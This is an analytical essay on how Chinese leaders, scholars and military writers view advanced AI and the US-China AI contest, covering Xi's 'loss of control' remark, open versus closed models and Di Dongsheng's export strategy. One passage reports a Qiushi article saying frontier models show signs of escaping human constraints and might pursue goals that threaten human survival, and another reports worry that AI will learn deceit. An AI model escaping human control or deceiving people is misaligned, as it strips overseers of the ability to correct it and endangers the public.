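In 2026 Chinese leaders became more worried about what advanced AI might do. At the World AI Conference in July, Xi said that people must make sure AI "always remains under human control", in ChinaTalk's translation. Arcesati wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech that it contained his first known reference to "loss of control" (失控) as a danger specific to AI. She was not sure he meant AI pursuing its own goals. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or independence from foreign suppliers.

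Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group plausibly explained the change by saying that officials considered the dangers of frontier AI remote when Chinese models were well behind, but that those models had now almost caught up. Xinhua's commentary on the speech still began its advice with the economy and described AI as a new engine of growth.

*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), published in *Qiushi* on 16 November, was more explicit. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But it is a single signed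 article, and a shorter version on the journal's website (2026) eleven days later kept the remedies but omitted the intelligence explosion.

Aschenbrenner argues in his essay that an intelligence explosion would make an American lead irreversible. Qing Yuan describes such an explosion only as a danger to everyone. Later in the article, Qing Yuan makes the usual complaint that "individual countries" impose export controls, form exclusive clubs and widen the gap between rich and poor nations, but does not suggest that any of them might use an intelligence explosion to defeat China.

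Other Chinese writers who take advanced AI seriously make the same choice. Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University, wrote in August that AI already reasons more rigorously than the best human minds, though it lacks their creativity (Tang, 2026, in *作答人工智能发展的时代之问*). Tang asks whether humans can avoid handing over their place as masters of the world, rather than which country would take that place, and he worries that AI will learn from human deceit and war. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, writing under the headline "Better slow than sorry" in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), argues for putting safety before superintelligence.

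### A Chinese Mythos

Claude Mythos is an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the White House began vetting frontier models before release. In June 2026, a co-founder of Zhipu, now called Z.ai, predicted that China would have an equally capable model by the end of the year. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

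ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* described three things Beijing might do with such a model: allow its developer to publish it, release it in stages starting with ministries and trusted companies, or keep it secret for the state. Three of the four staff members who gave odds rated secrecy least likely, at 10% to 20%. The fourth, Irene Zhang, thought it most likely, at 45%, because China had built its atomic bomb and whole industrial cities in secret.

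These are outsiders' guesses, but the choice between open and closed models would be informative, since a government that thought a model could decide the contest would probably not give it away. Chan listed a turn from open to closed models among the signs that Beijing had started racing. But regulators might also close a model because they fear hackers, and companies might do it to make money.

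Chinese companies were still publishing powerful models. In *从技术变革到全球治理* ("From Technological Change to Global Governance"), Zhou Li (周力, 2026) reported in September that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had beaten Mythos 5 on one test of finding security flaws. Zhou took this as a success for China's open approach and did not suggest that the state should have kept the model. Zhou does not include AGI among the three trends that Zhou thinks define world AI, which are the rivalry between open and closed models, the need for electricity and growing government involvement.

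### Di Dongsheng's third countries

In a September 2025 essay, Di Dongsheng, the Renmin University political economist who compared open models to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities, makes the fullest Chinese argument that something other than AGI will decide the contest. Di often exchanges views with officials at the Foreign Ministry and China's main planning agency, but the essay presents his own.

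Di writes that Americans hope to win the strategic competition by beating China to the "singularity", the point at which AI surpasses people and keeps accelerating. He compares the idea to a Daoist adept's search for immortality. A superintelligence could then deliver what he calls a "dimension reduction strike" (降维打击), a term from Liu Cixin's science fiction for an advanced civilisation crushing a backward one.

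But Di doubts that AI will ever reach the singularity, though he thinks it may keep getting closer. He thinks the American technology industry, under pressure from Chinese competitors, takes comfort in the dream of reaching it. He expects the AI bubble to burst by 2030 and advises investors to move into gold, silver and yuan.

He says American chip sanctions failed and prompted China to build its own supply chain, which should let it go on the offensive within five years. On algorithms, he worries that higher American salaries will draw away China's best mathematicians. He concludes that data and cash flow will probably be decisive, because more than six billion people live outside China and the United States, and whichever country's AI absorbs their data and earns money from them will improve faster.

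Di therefore wants Beijing to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get Chinese AI into as many countries as possible, "even at a loss if necessary". This would include household robots, medical diagnosis and military systems. He also wants Chinese developers to keep giving models away, so that Chinese AI spreads abroad as the country's cheap manufactured goods did.

The plan has a gap, because a foreign company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers sends China neither data nor money. Brookings describes how Chinese firms try to solve this by giving away the model and charging for related services, but Di's argument holds only if most users buy those services. His timetable also depends on slow progress. If AI speeds up its own development, as Amodei reports, a country could spend years winning customers and still lose to one with better models.

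If Di is right, China has much more to fear from the American programme to export complete packages of AI than from a secret AGI project in Nevada, because the exports could give the United States hegemony in other countries' markets.

### What military writers feared before ChatGPT

Long before Americans talked of an AGI Manhattan Project, Chinese military writers were thinking about a lead that nobody could close. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines all 140 articles published between 1988 and 2022 in CNKI, China's largest academic database, with both 智能 ("intelligent") and 军事 ("military") in the title. Most of the writers were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts or academics.

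Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, and its name appears more often than those of all other countries combined. The writers treat the country as both a threat and a model. Interest grew after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy in late 2014, a plan to keep its military edge through new technology, and again after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. Wang Li, of a state-owned defence electronics company, wrote in 2017 that the United States wanted to widen its lead over potential opponents.

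Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University came closest to the decisive-advantage reading. In 2016 he argued that an army could catch up late on machinery, and even on information technology, but that in intelligent warfare, "Once we can’t catch up, we may never catch up", because war might not leave enough time. He was describing the danger of being behind, and although he plainly thought a decisive advantage was possible, he did not say that Washington was planning for one. A minority urged caution, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned in 2022 that reforms based on exaggerated hopes for AI could damage the armed forces.

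The study dates from 2024, but its newest articles are from 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that year. It therefore describes an earlier period, when China was far behind and trying to catch up, and the writers were discussing battlefield AI, not AGI. Searching for titles containing "military" also favours people who already think AI matters in war, and counting mentions of America doesn't show what aims the writers attributed to it. Running the same search on articles since 2023, with *tongyong rengong zhineng* ("artificial general intelligence") added, would show whether Hu Xiaofeng's fear now extends to AGI.

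### Have these readings changed Chinese policy?

China was trying to make its own chips before any of the seven American cases. It launched its large state funds for semiconductors in 2014, and Xi was stressing control of core technologies by 2018. American restrictions gave the effort a stronger justification and probably sped it up. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written after a visit to the Shanghai conference, described an industry adapting to its shortage of computing power. But the shortage would have forced companies to adapt whatever officials thought the Americans wanted.

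Beijing's response to the H200 is the most likely case of its view of American ambitions changing policy. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the chip to China, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. Chan argues that a government sprinting to AGI would have bought as many as it could. A government that expected the United States to gain an irreversible lead within a few years would probably have done the same. But if it expected a long contest and suspected that Washington wanted China to depend on American chips, it would accept slower progress in return for a secure supply. The import limits fit this second view, though a desire to protect a young industry would also explain them.

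Chinese successes have changed policy at least as visibly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that DeepSeek's January 2025 model gave the leadership new confidence. Officials invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings and urged local governments to adopt AI faster. The study of military articles argues that China's 2017 AI plan closely imitated two White House reports from 2016, although it acknowledges that some Chinese AI programmes were older.

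Much of this could be wrong if Beijing has made a decision in secret. Chan's test relies partly on whether Beijing is gathering its computing power in one place, but ChinaTalk notes that nobody outside China knows with confidence how much computing power it has, and that satellite pictures of a data centre don't show which chips are inside. Summaries, translation and censorship also limit the public record. A Chinese scholar who thought America was about to win would have trouble publishing that, so calm public statements are weak evidence that Chinese officials and experts are confident in private.

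No available document connects a Chinese interpretation of American aims to a decision in Beijing. Li and Yang's paper on Stargate, which grew out of ministry-commissioned research, comes closest, but China was already pursuing most of what the paper recommended.
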